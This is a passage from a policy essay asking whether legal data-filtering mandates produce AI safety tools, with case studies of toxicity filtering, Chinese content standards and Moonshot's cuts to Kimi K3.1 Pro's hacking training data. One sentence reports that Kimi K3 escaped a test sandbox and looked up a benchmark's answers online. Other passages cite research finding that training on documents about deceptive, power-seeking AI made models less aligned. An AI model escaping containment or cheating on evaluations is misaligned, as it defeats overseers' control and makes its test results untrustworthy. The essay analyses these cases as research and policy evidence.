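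This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from abusive text, but it is weaker evidence against ordinary toxicity filters. C4 had already been filtered with Shutterstock's list, and Li and colleagues added concentrated toxic text from one forum. They did not compare a normal web corpus before and after filtering. The share of forum text that worked best was about six times the share of text that the Hindi project set aside as toxic, although the two teams defined toxicity differently. Steering also works only while someone applies it, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave it off and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

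### Labelling and rewriting

Defenders of filtering can reply that developers can label toxic text instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two labelling methods from earlier research. One adds a toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The developer then prompts the finished model with the label for harmless text. These methods lowered the Toxigen score to 22.0 and 19.0, about as low as strong steering did for the C4-only model. They hardly helped on the other set of prompts, where the scores were 28.3 and 30.1.

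In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) combined labelling with rewriting to clean old public-domain books and newspapers, which are too scarce to delete freely. Ordinary filters also misclassify such text. In one collection of historical newspapers, a word on the usual lists of insults always referred to female dogs or other animals. The team trained a classifier to score text from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination. Their method keeps mildly toxic text in the corpus with a content warning and rewrites the worst passages. They checked the classifier's training labels against human judgements of only about 15 passages, so its scores may be unreliable for unusual texts. Maini and colleagues also used rewriting, as one of several measures that made their model less likely to give harmful answers.

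Developers can use these methods only where the law lets them keep the material. Adding a warning label to an image of child abuse, for example, would not make it legal to keep.

### Why weapons knowledge is probably different

Li and colleagues did not test dangerous knowledge, and there are good reasons to doubt that their result extends to it. As the *Deep Ignorance* team suspected, a model can learn to be abusive from ordinary language but needs precise facts to explain how to grow a pathogen. Examples of abuse therefore help a model recognise and avoid it, whereas a model that has never learned the facts behind a weapon has nothing to suppress. Training a model on text that is one-tenth weapons protocols might well give it a clearer internal concept of weapons, but it would also teach the model how to make them. Anyone who then switched off the steering would have a much more dangerous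 model.

A model needs to recognise a question about nerve agents to refuse it, but it can learn that sarin is a weapon without learning how to synthesise it. Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging because their models refused medical questions more reliably after token filtering had removed most of their medical knowledge.

It is harder to decide whether to filter text about badly behaved AI systems. A model might need examples of deception to recognise it, as with abuse, but Tice and colleagues found that training on invented documents about misaligned AI made models less aligned. This is consistent with the 4chan experiment, in which the extra toxic text also made the model worse until the researchers corrected it by steering. It is not yet known whether steering would work equally well against deception.

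A developer who applied one policy to all harmful text would probably handle some of it badly. Deleting all of it could leave a model poor at recognising abuse, while keeping all of it with labels would leave the model able to explain how to make a weapon.

### Does compliance displace safety work?

The claim that legal filtering takes staff and computing power from safety work is so far only an argument. None of the audits and experiments above measured how a developer divides its budget or its engineers' time.

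The argument looks weak for computing. The FineWeb team needed 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to run an educational-quality classifier over 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $18,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The team used an estimated 80,000 hours to train small models for testing its design choices. A compliance classifier of similar size would be a minor expense for a large company. Skilled staff are a more plausible bottleneck, because someone has to decide what the classifier should detect, label examples and investigate mistakes.

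A related worry is that developers stop at what a rule requires. The poor grades for the EU's training-data summaries fit this, but developers were already vague before the EU required those summaries. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that the recent ones mostly described their filters in general terms. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mentioned no method for removing harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute this to developers shifting their attention from the training data to corrections made after pretraining. *Apertus* provides a small counterexample. The Apertus developers built a toxicity filter, which neither of the AI Act's two data duties calls for, and released the classifiers for others to use.

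The better-supported worry is that work on one kind of harm does little to reduce another. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Shutterstock's list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be quite different.

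The researchers also ran sentences that had passed all four filters through Llama Guard, a Meta model that screens chatbot conversations. About a third of its flags were for privacy and 6.7 percent were for weapons, which none of the four filters was designed to detect. Some of those flags were surely mistaken, since the students would have kept most of what such models flagged too. Still, a company that relied on these four filters would have little protection against dangerous knowledge.

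Tice and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their best-behaved model standard safety training after pretraining, and it became slightly more misaligned. They attribute this to a mismatch between the safety training examples, which dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse, and the documents they had added during pretraining, which concerned deception and power-seeking. If they are right, even training that developers already call safety training can fail to address the behaviour that most worries alignment researchers.

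### How much of this is the law's fault

Most of the measured damage came from filters that no law required, so repealing data laws would not remove them. A photo company wrote C4's word list to avoid embarrassing search results, and the quality filters that removed far more text were meant to produce better models. Developers also use crude lists to block words outside training data. NYU's *Banned* describes the list used by GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher who studied the list, doubted that regulation was behind it, though he thought GitHub might have wanted to avoid being regulated.

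The law could still make over-removal worse by punishing only one kind of mistake. Suppose a page has probability *p* of being illegal, keeping an illegal page costs the developer *L*, and losing a harmless page costs *v*. Deleting the page is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*v*

Suppose a developer loses *L* by keeping an illegal page and gains *v* by keeping a harmless one. If *L* is 9 times *v*, the developer should delete pages that are more than 10 percent likely to be illegal. If a new fine raises *L* to 99 times *v*, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the developer deletes many more harmless pages along with the illegal ones. The people who wrote the harmless pages bear much of the loss, so the developer may set *v* too low even without a fine. This is a prediction from incentives, and confirming it would require records of a developer's thresholds before and after a new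 law.

Disclosure rules could have the opposite effect. Dodge and colleagues want developers to document what their filters exclude as well as what the corpus contains, and Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues want word lists published with figures on how often each list flags each group of people. The EU's template does little to encourage such disclosure, since developers need only give a general description of their measures against illegal content.

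## China's content rules as a test case

China tells developers how to filter training data in much more detail than the European Union. Two national standards from 2025 cover which sources to reject, how many keywords to use, what classifiers should recognise and how to check the result. If data rules regularly lead to safety tools, some should have appeared in China, where companies also train some of the strongest open-weight models.

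### Two recommended standards

GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. GB/T 45652-2025 covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so neither is formally binding. But GB/T 45654 supports the state filing and registration process for services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants its filing accepted has a strong reason to follow it.

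*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a translation of GB/T 45654 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET notes that the final standard contains much more than an earlier draft about keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. It doubts whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

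CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a second translation with the same main title, covers a March 2024 draft of GB/T 45652. China finalised that standard in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text by November. The figures below come from the March 2024 draft and from a May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654, available in a policy database as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The final versions may differ.

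### How a website would fare under the drafts

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to collect a forum with a million posts. Under the draft of GB/T 45654, it must first assess the forum, and it may not collect anything if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection. If 6 percent of the posts are unacceptable, the developer cannot use the other 940,000, however good its filter is. If 4 percent are unacceptable, it can keep the forum and filter out the bad posts. Developers therefore need only a rough estimate to reject the worst sources, and a precise filter is useful only for the rest.

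The developer must then filter all the data it has kept, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. The draft of GB/T 45652 lists 29 risks that these methods should detect. It also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum keywords for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 |
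| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | None |

CSET points out that safety in this draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The keyword minimums prioritize political content, but they add up to only 2,500, so a developer can choose what the other 7,500 keywords cover. It could use them for the names of pathogens and nerve agents, though the draft gives it no particular reason to.

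The list of risks doesn't mention weapons knowledge or hacking. A developer might read the entries on terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws" broadly enough to include bomb-making instructions. But a filter trained to recognise extremist propaganda would probably let through a virology paper with a dangerous protocol, because the paper doesn't promote terrorism.

### A check that rare documents would pass

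The draft of GB/T 45652 also describes how to test the filtered data. An evaluator picks at least 4,000 samples for people to read, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. At least 10 percent of the data is then checked with keywords, classifiers or similar methods, and 98 percent of that must be clean.

The manual test works well for common problems. If 5 percent of a corpus were unacceptable, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 bad documents. The limit is 160, so the corpus would pass by luck only about once in 500 attempts.

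Documents about weapons are much rarer. At the 0.94 percent rate from *Deep Ignorance*, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 38, so a developer could pass without removing any of them, even if the list did cover biological weapons.

The automated test has a different weakness. If a developer uses the same classifier to filter the corpus and then to check it, the check will miss whatever the filter missed.

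### Addresses for every document

The Chinese rules on provenance look more useful for safety than the rules on content. The draft of GB/T 45652 requires every sample from the web to be labeled with its URL, and every sample from a third-party dataset with the names of the dataset and its supplier. Evaluators check at least 100 samples from each type of source. The EU's public summaries, by comparison, list only the domains that supplied the most data.

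Such records could help a developer trace poisoned data, but the draft names data poisoning as a risk, so the mandate already covers that use. Using the records to trace why a model deceives its users would be a new purpose and a clearer example of spillover, but no Chinese developer is known to have done this.

### What Chinese developers disclose

The draft of GB/T 45654 could also lead companies to create the labelled examples that a safety filter needs. Companies must write labelling rules for each of the 29 risks and for two more that concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specialised services. They must also train and test their annotators and have a second person approve every safety label. Staff at a company that did all this could learn to label dangerous protocols with expert help.

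There is little public evidence that this has happened. DeepSeek-V3's technical report, which Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, describes no harm filter. DeepSeek may well have filtered its data anyway, since the Chinese committee behind the standards had published an earlier set of requirements in February 2024, well before the model's release. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash, another Chinese model, combined safety scoring with quality scoring, which is as consistent with ordinary quality control as with compliance.

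Companies have reasons to include such details in a government filing but not in a paper. A published keyword library would help users get around the filter and show foreign customers which political subjects the company had removed.

Some Chinese safety classifiers are public, including Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025 to screen users' prompts and models' answers. Its categories include violence, politically sensitive topics, personal information and copyright. These resemble the list in the standards, but Western moderation tools cover many of the same categories, and no public record seems to connect Qwen3Guard to keyword libraries or labels that Alibaba made for compliance. Even a proven connection might not be a spillover, because the draft of GB/T 45654 already requires companies to detect illegal and unhealthy prompts with keywords and classifiers.

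### What Moonshot removed

A filter against hacking skills would be a better candidate, because hacking is not on the list of risks. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced such a measure in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the model's weights in November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest language model in the controlled experiments on filtering. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training (the training that follows pretraining).

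Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this ability to security-related text in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept general coding tasks.

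It measured the effect with an internal test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It has three attempts at each task, without strict limits on time or output length.

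A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it was. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the share of tasks solved would be

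1 − (1 − *p*)³

The chance of success on one attempt would then be about 54 percent without the cuts and 43 percent with them, a reduction of about a fifth. This is only a rough illustration, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Antipov also warns against concluding that the model could break into eight out of ten programs, because the test gives it a hint and code with a known flaw.

The comparison shows that removing data can measurably weaken a dangerous skill in a very large model. But it suggests that a skill is harder to filter out than a body of facts. Writing an exploit depends heavily on programming, debugging and completing long tasks, all of which Moonshot wanted to keep. The cuts also came late. The published accounts mention mid-training and reinforcement learning but not the pretraining corpus, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining.

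It is unclear how much, if at all, the cuts weakened ordinary coding ability. The released model did well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, scoring 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

The released model is still good at hacking. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated computer networks and found it about as good as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Users can also train it further on security tasks, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the ability Moonshot removed.

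### Moonshot's stated reason

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). But it didn't want to remove the model's hacking ability altogether, because an open-weight model can help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

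How well the cuts fit this principle depends on which models count. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by nearly 5 percentage points, while the released version trails it by about the same amount. The cuts kept Moonshot from releasing an open-weight model that would have outscored DeepSeek's. But the "absolute" frontier presumably includes closed models, and Moonshot says the released model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If the unfiltered version was also behind them, the principle did not require the cuts.

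### Reputation

Moonshot had good reasons to want to look responsible. In July 2026, American and British government testers published a joint evaluation of its previous model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American systems, but that AISI still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The White House accused Moonshot that month of using banned Nvidia chips, and Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused it of training K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. In August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

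Publishing the cuts let Moonshot respond to at least the concern about misuse. But a company interested only in good publicity might have left out the 90.5 percent figure, which shows how capable its training method is and how little the cuts achieved. Moonshot may have been worried about misuse, as it said. Either motive, publicity or worry about misuse, would fit the no-difference view, because neither depends on a legal duty.

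### Anticipation of export controls

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions relate to AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to discover software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that certain exports require advance registration while the final list is pending.

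Moonshot could hardly have made the cuts in response to the published draft, because a week is almost certainly too short to change the data for two stages of training, train a model with trillions of parameters, and compare it with a version trained on the original data. But the company might have known that tighter controls were coming. China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) mentions earlier press reports that the authorities were considering them. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), however, describes the revision as part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade.

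The size of the cuts also counts against this explanation. A model that solves 81 percent of difficult exploit tasks would still seem to be a tool for exploiting vulnerabilities, so a company worried about a ban would have had reason to cut more. China Money Network reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, though the other accounts don't confirm this. If so, K3.1 Pro would exceed the limit whatever its training data contained. It is unclear whether publishing weights online would count as an export. Moonshot might still have hoped that a visible precaution would make officials more lenient.

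If Moonshot was preparing for the proposed export controls, regulation would deserve some credit for the cuts. But the cuts would be early compliance with a safety rule rather than a spillover, because the controls are meant to limit the spread of hacking tools.

### Reuse of compliance tools

The Moonshot case is a spillover only if Moonshot reused tools it built to meet the content standards. Moonshot runs a public chatbot in China, so it presumably has keyword libraries, classifiers and people who label data. Any of these could have helped it find security-related text in the mid-training data. If it did reuse them, the case would pass the third test, because the hacking filter has a purpose that the content standards don't mention.

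Nothing in the published accounts supports this. They don't explain how Moonshot identified the material or mention the content standards or any earlier filter. A keyword library about separatism and pornography would do little to find exploit code, so Moonshot would have needed new keywords or new training examples.

Part of the work may not have required a filter. Moonshot's reinforcement learning covers "hundreds of downstream domains". If its engineers already sort tasks by domain, they could have removed most of the security tasks by leaving out a few categories. For the mid-training text, they could have used one of the company's own language models to label documents. A company that can train K3.1 Pro would have had both options without content rules, so even if it did reuse a compliance tool, the rules may have saved it only a little time.

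## Whether the pattern is systematic

If Moonshot announced that it had adapted a compliance filter to find hacking data, the announcement would add one example to a short list of successes. It would still be unclear how often mandates lead to safety tools, because nobody keeps a list of the mandates that produced none.

### Why a list of successes can mislead

Suppose developers have built 100 tools to comply with various laws, and safety teams have reused 10 of them. Reuse is more interesting to write about, so researchers describe eight of the 10 reused tools but only nine of the other 90. Someone who surveyed the published cases would find reuse in eight of 17, or 47 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

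To avoid this error, a researcher would have to list the mandates first and then find out what each one produced. Making the list would also take judgement. The GDPR contains many separate duties, and the success rate depends on whether it counts as one mandate or twenty.

Secrecy causes the opposite error, because a company that adapted its privacy classifier to find weapons knowledge would gain little by announcing it. Published cases could therefore exaggerate how often people reuse public tools while missing most of the reuse inside companies. Public records don't show which error is larger.

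Stated motives are also unreliable, because people give different reasons to different audiences, as the French government and the UT1 list's maintainer did. A company might likewise emphasise compliance when talking to a regulator and model quality when talking to a customer. Budget papers written before the tool existed would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

### The cases side by side

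The table below shows whether each of the main cases meets the four tests for a spillover: (1) a mandate existed, (2) the mandate prompted the tool, (3) the tool later served a safety purpose outside the mandate, and (4) the tool would have come later or not at all without the mandate.

The table includes privacy-compliance software, which helps companies track personal data, record consent and handle deletion requests. Martin and von Grafenstein trace this industry directly to the GDPR in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic evidence. The United States leads this field partly because the law also created demand in North America.

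| Tool | Mandate | Date of tool against mandate | Stated motive | What carried over | Measured safety effect | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 blocklist | French school circular, 2004 | Probably older | Bandwidth, then law | The list, to web corpora | None measured | 1; 3 in part |
| Hash lists of abuse images | US ban and reporting duty | Grew through reports under the law | Finding illegal images | Nothing outside the mandate | 2,236 links removed from LAION-5B, within the mandate | 1, 2, probably 4 |
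| Deduplication | GDPR, 2016 | Main methods from 1993 and 1997 | Better search and models | Nothing known | None on dangerous knowledge | 1 |
| Personal-data scrubbing | GDPR, 2016 | Detectors from the 1990s or earlier | Privacy | Nothing known | None | 1; 2 in part |
| Machine unlearning | EU court ruling, 2014; GDPR, 2016 | First paper 2015, more in 2019 | Deletion rights, security | Problem set-up and some techniques | Suppresses dangerous knowledge, which often returns | 1, 2, 3; 4 unknown |
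| Privacy-compliance software | GDPR, 2016 | Grew from the mid-2010s | Compliance | Nothing known | None | 1, 2, probably 4 |
| EngGPT2 copyright filter | AI Act, duty from 2025 | 2026 | Compliance | Nothing known | None | 1, 2; 4 unknown |
| Public training-data summaries | AI Act, duty from 2025 | Mostly 2026 | Compliance | Nothing known | None | 1, 2, probably 4 |
| Simpler AI opt-out signal | AI Act, duty from 2025 | 2026 | Website owners' control | Nothing known | None | 1; 2 in part |
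| Chinese keyword libraries and labels | Content standards, 2024–25 | Not public | Presumably compliance | Nothing confirmed | None | 1; probably 2 |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking data | None confirmed | 2026 | Limiting misuse | No compliance tool known | Exploit score of 81 percent instead of 90.5 | None confirmed |
| *Deep Ignorance* weapons filter | None found | 2025 | Safety | Parts from machine learning and earlier safety work | Near-chance scores on one hazardous-biology test | None |
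| Constitutional AI | None | 2022 | Safety | Reverse: cited in the European Parliament's assurances | Not relevant here | None |
| Anthropic's CBRN classifiers | None | 2025 | Safety | Reverse: proposed for copyright filtering | About a third less CBRN knowledge in the original use | None |

The first ten rows begin with a mandate. None passes all four tests, though unlearning comes closest. Five clearly pass the second test, so mandates do lead people to build things, but of those five, only unlearning has a known safety use outside its mandate.

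Complete spillovers, in which regulation produces a tool that AI safety later uses, may be uncommon in general because a tool that nobody would build without a law tends to have few uses beyond complying with it. A public training-data summary is one example. Deduplication spread widely because it was useful for many purposes, but that also gave developers reasons to adopt it without a law.

Ten cases can't establish this, though. If they were a random sample and the true success rate were *p*, the chance of finding no successes would be

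(1 − *p*)¹⁰

which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.26. A true rate of one in four would therefore be hard to rule out even with a random sample, and this sample isn't random. Seven of the ten rows involve just two European laws.

The tally supports the claims that legal duties often produce tools and that ideas from privacy research have reached safety research at least once. It doesn't support the claim that mandates regularly supply safety filters. It has no bearing on the diversion view, because none of the cases includes figures on staff or budgets. There are only two transfers from safety to compliance, one of them just a proposal, which is too few to show which direction is more common.

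### Innovation after the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR with much larger samples. Most use difference-in-differences, which measures how much something changed among people or firms exposed to a law and subtracts the change among those less exposed. The second change is an estimate of what would have happened without the law, so the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, came closest to testing whether the GDPR led to new privacy technology. They used data on 276,638 patenting firms outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. The GDPR covers foreign firms that target European consumers, so Frey and Presidente compared firms in industries more exposed to Europe with firms in industries less exposed. They identified GDPR-related patents by words such as "privacy" and "data consent". One such patent describes a way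 to honour the right to be forgotten in a blockchain.

Firms in industries that imported more digital products and services from Europe filed more GDPR-related patents after 2018 (coefficient 0.54, standard error 0.27), but firms in industries that sold more to European consumers did not. The positive result, from 2,295 observations, only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Frey and Presidente don't claim that the GDPR necessarily caused the changes they found.

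The total number of patents did not change significantly. Martin and von Grafenstein infer that firms changed what they invented without inventing more, which would fit the diversion view. But the total may be too crude to reveal an increase. If privacy patents made up 1 percent of a firm's patents, a 50 percent increase in them would raise the total by only half a percent, which this study could easily miss.

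Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared applications to the European Patent Office from the EU and the United States. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, privacy-technology patents grew by 22.6 percent in the EU and 47.4 percent in the United States. EU growth was higher when they counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they treat as a sign of quality. Those patents grew by 70.9 percent in the EU and 44.2 percent in the United States.

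The GDPR may have discouraged minor patents while sustaining valuable ones. However, international teamwork is a rough measure of a patent's quality, and the privacy category covers computer security and cryptography in general. American firms that serve Europeans must also obey the GDPR, so the United States is an imperfect comparison group. A further test compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018. The EU's privacy-technology share was later 4.6 percentage points lower than the mix's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

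### Patents on AI

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found a larger effect on AI. Using 559,962 American AI patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, they compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws and estimated that the GDPR reduced AI patents in EU countries by 10.8 percent a year.

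The main objection is that the study dates the effect from 2011, seven years before the law applied and a year before it was formally proposed. The study argues that inventors were already anticipating stricter rules, and it reports that the effect holds with 2016 or 2018 as the starting year. But the deep-learning boom began at about the same time as the study's main period and was strongest outside Europe. The boom could have opened a gap between Europe and other regions that would appear with any of the three starting years.

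In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) studied both the direction and the amount of AI research by comparing patent applications from applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets. The applications came from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. The more exposed applicants shifted from methods that need a lot of data towards methods that need less. Martin and von Grafenstein put the changes for EU companies at 1.6 percent more data-saving patents, 1.5 percent fewer data-intensive patents and 1.1 percent fewer AI patents overall. These effects are small, and the data-saving group includes methods as different as hand-written rules and synthetic data.

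*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021. It found no statistically significant change in the number or type of patents. With so few countries, the study could easily have missed a change of 1 or 2 percent. Israel is also a doubtful comparison, and Yoon and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis because its privacy law was about as strict as the GDPR.

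### Apps, cloud computing and company data

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and probably overestimated the exits. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that Google had purged low-quality apps and changed its review process around the same time. Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's app revenue, which makes it harder to believe that a European law removed a third of the apps.

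*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare its European and American customers. By 2020, European firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing power than expected from their earlier trend and the American firms' growth. But the shortfall was largest among manufacturers, which probably handle less personal data than software companies. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that the American AI boom explains much of the gap.

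Surveys of German firms by the research centre ZEW give a more modest picture. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, an analysis that followed firms to 2020 found no fall in total innovation. Sales of products that were new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 percent, while sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9 percent. Some of the apparent extra innovation may have been changes that firms made only to comply.

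Cao and Kretschmer's study, which Martin and von Grafenstein also review, comes closest to showing a spillover. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with a larger share of the European market later invested more in AI and had more profitable uses for it. Cao and Kretschmer argue that the GDPR forced these companies to organize their data, a costly job they had been postponing, and that AI systems needed data organized in the same way. A legal duty might also help a safety team this way. But the sample is tiny, market share is an indirect measure of exposure to the law, and the benefit was commercial.

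Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has reduced innovation on balance, whereas Tomić and Dragičević reject the idea that European regulation suppresses it. The evidence that regulation changes the direction of innovation is mixed, but it is somewhat better than the evidence that regulation greatly changes the amount.

### From patents and apps to filters

These studies bear mainly on the second test. If the GDPR did lead firms to develop privacy technology, a data mandate could more plausibly lead a developer to build a filter. None of the studies tracked whether a safety team reused an invention.

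Patents are also a poor record of data filters. The filters and unlearning methods in the table mostly appeared in papers, public code or company documents, and a company with a valuable filter may keep it secret. Meyers and de Streel point out that digital innovation often happens in universities and open-source communities, which patent counts can easily miss. The number of apps in a store is even less relevant, because apps are products that use data and we can learn almost nothing from counting them about tools for removing it.

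Synthetic data may be an exception, since privacy law might have helped alignment indirectly by encouraging companies to produce it. The patent shift that Frey and colleagues found is consistent with this, but their results would need to separate synthetic data from the other data-saving methods to support it directly.

The studies also offer some indirect evidence for the diversion view. Frey and Presidente found that profits fell by 2.1 percent at the more exposed technology firms, while spending on wages rose. They cite reports that Facebook hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the GDPR. Such hiring doesn't necessarily take anyone away from safety work. But Martin and von Grafenstein report that members of a Scandinavian medical research consortium said they had spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. A small AI developer might face the same problem.

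### Four feasible tests

Researchers could study filtering tools directly with records that are already public or that companies could reasonably share. The table lists the results that would favour each view.

| Test | Supply view | No-difference view | Diversion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of code releases | Compliance tools multiply after a law, and safety projects adopt them | Compliance tools follow the same trend as other data tools | Compliance releases rise while the same developers release fewer safety tools |
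| Developers inside and outside a law's reach | Covered developers filter out more dangerous knowledge, using compliance tools | Both groups filter equally well | Covered developers do less safety filtering |
| Citations and code history | Safety projects reuse compliance tools more often than similar tools built for quality | They reuse both kinds equally often | Programmers move from safety projects to compliance projects, and little code moves back |
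| Public summaries and technical reports | Developers describe extending a compliance filter to safety | Their safety filters are older than the duty | Compliance measures expand while safety filtering shrinks |

The study of release dates would use the histories of public code and model repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A researcher would count new tools for a regulated task, such as masking personal data, before and after a law takes effect, then compare the change with that for an unregulated task, such as identifying a text's language.

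The researcher should decide in advance how to measure growth. Suppose yearly releases of masking tools rise from 10 to 30, while those of language tools rise from 20 to 40. Both rise by 20, so comparing the increases shows no effect. But releases of masking tools tripled while those of language tools doubled, so comparing the ratios shows a 50 percent advantage for masking tools.

The main source of error is that developers may start work years before a law applies. Tomić and Dragičević found that a running count of EU privacy documents predicted privacy patents better than the GDPR's start date did. Including the count reduced the estimated effect of the start date from 0.44 to 0.01. Part of this may be coincidence, since a running count can only rise and patents were rising too. Still, a careful study would check when a law was proposed and adopted as well as when it took effect.

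The GDPR and the AI Act both apply to foreign companies that serve Europe, so researchers can't use nationality alone to separate developers a law covers from those it doesn't. They could instead compare open-weight models released in the months before and after 2 August 2025, because the AI Act gives providers two more years to publish summaries for models released before that date. They would need release dates, details of each developer's filters, and scores on tests of hazardous and ordinary biology. The scores on ordinary biology would help distinguish a filtered model from one that is weak at science.

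The main problem with this comparison is that companies choose their release dates. A developer with poor records might have rushed a model out in July 2025, which would make the later models look better for reasons unrelated to the law. Models from the same company may also share most of their training data, so the earlier and later models could differ very little even if the law eventually has a large effect.

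Researchers would avoid some of the bias in the table of cases by starting with every compliance tool released in a given period. They would match each one with a similar tool built only for quality, then trace both through later citations, copied code, shared authors and software dependencies. The largest gap would be internal software, which interviews with engineers could partly cover. Citations can also exaggerate reuse, because safety papers sometimes cite compliance work only as background. Researchers should count a transfer only if they can identify the code, data or method that someone reused.

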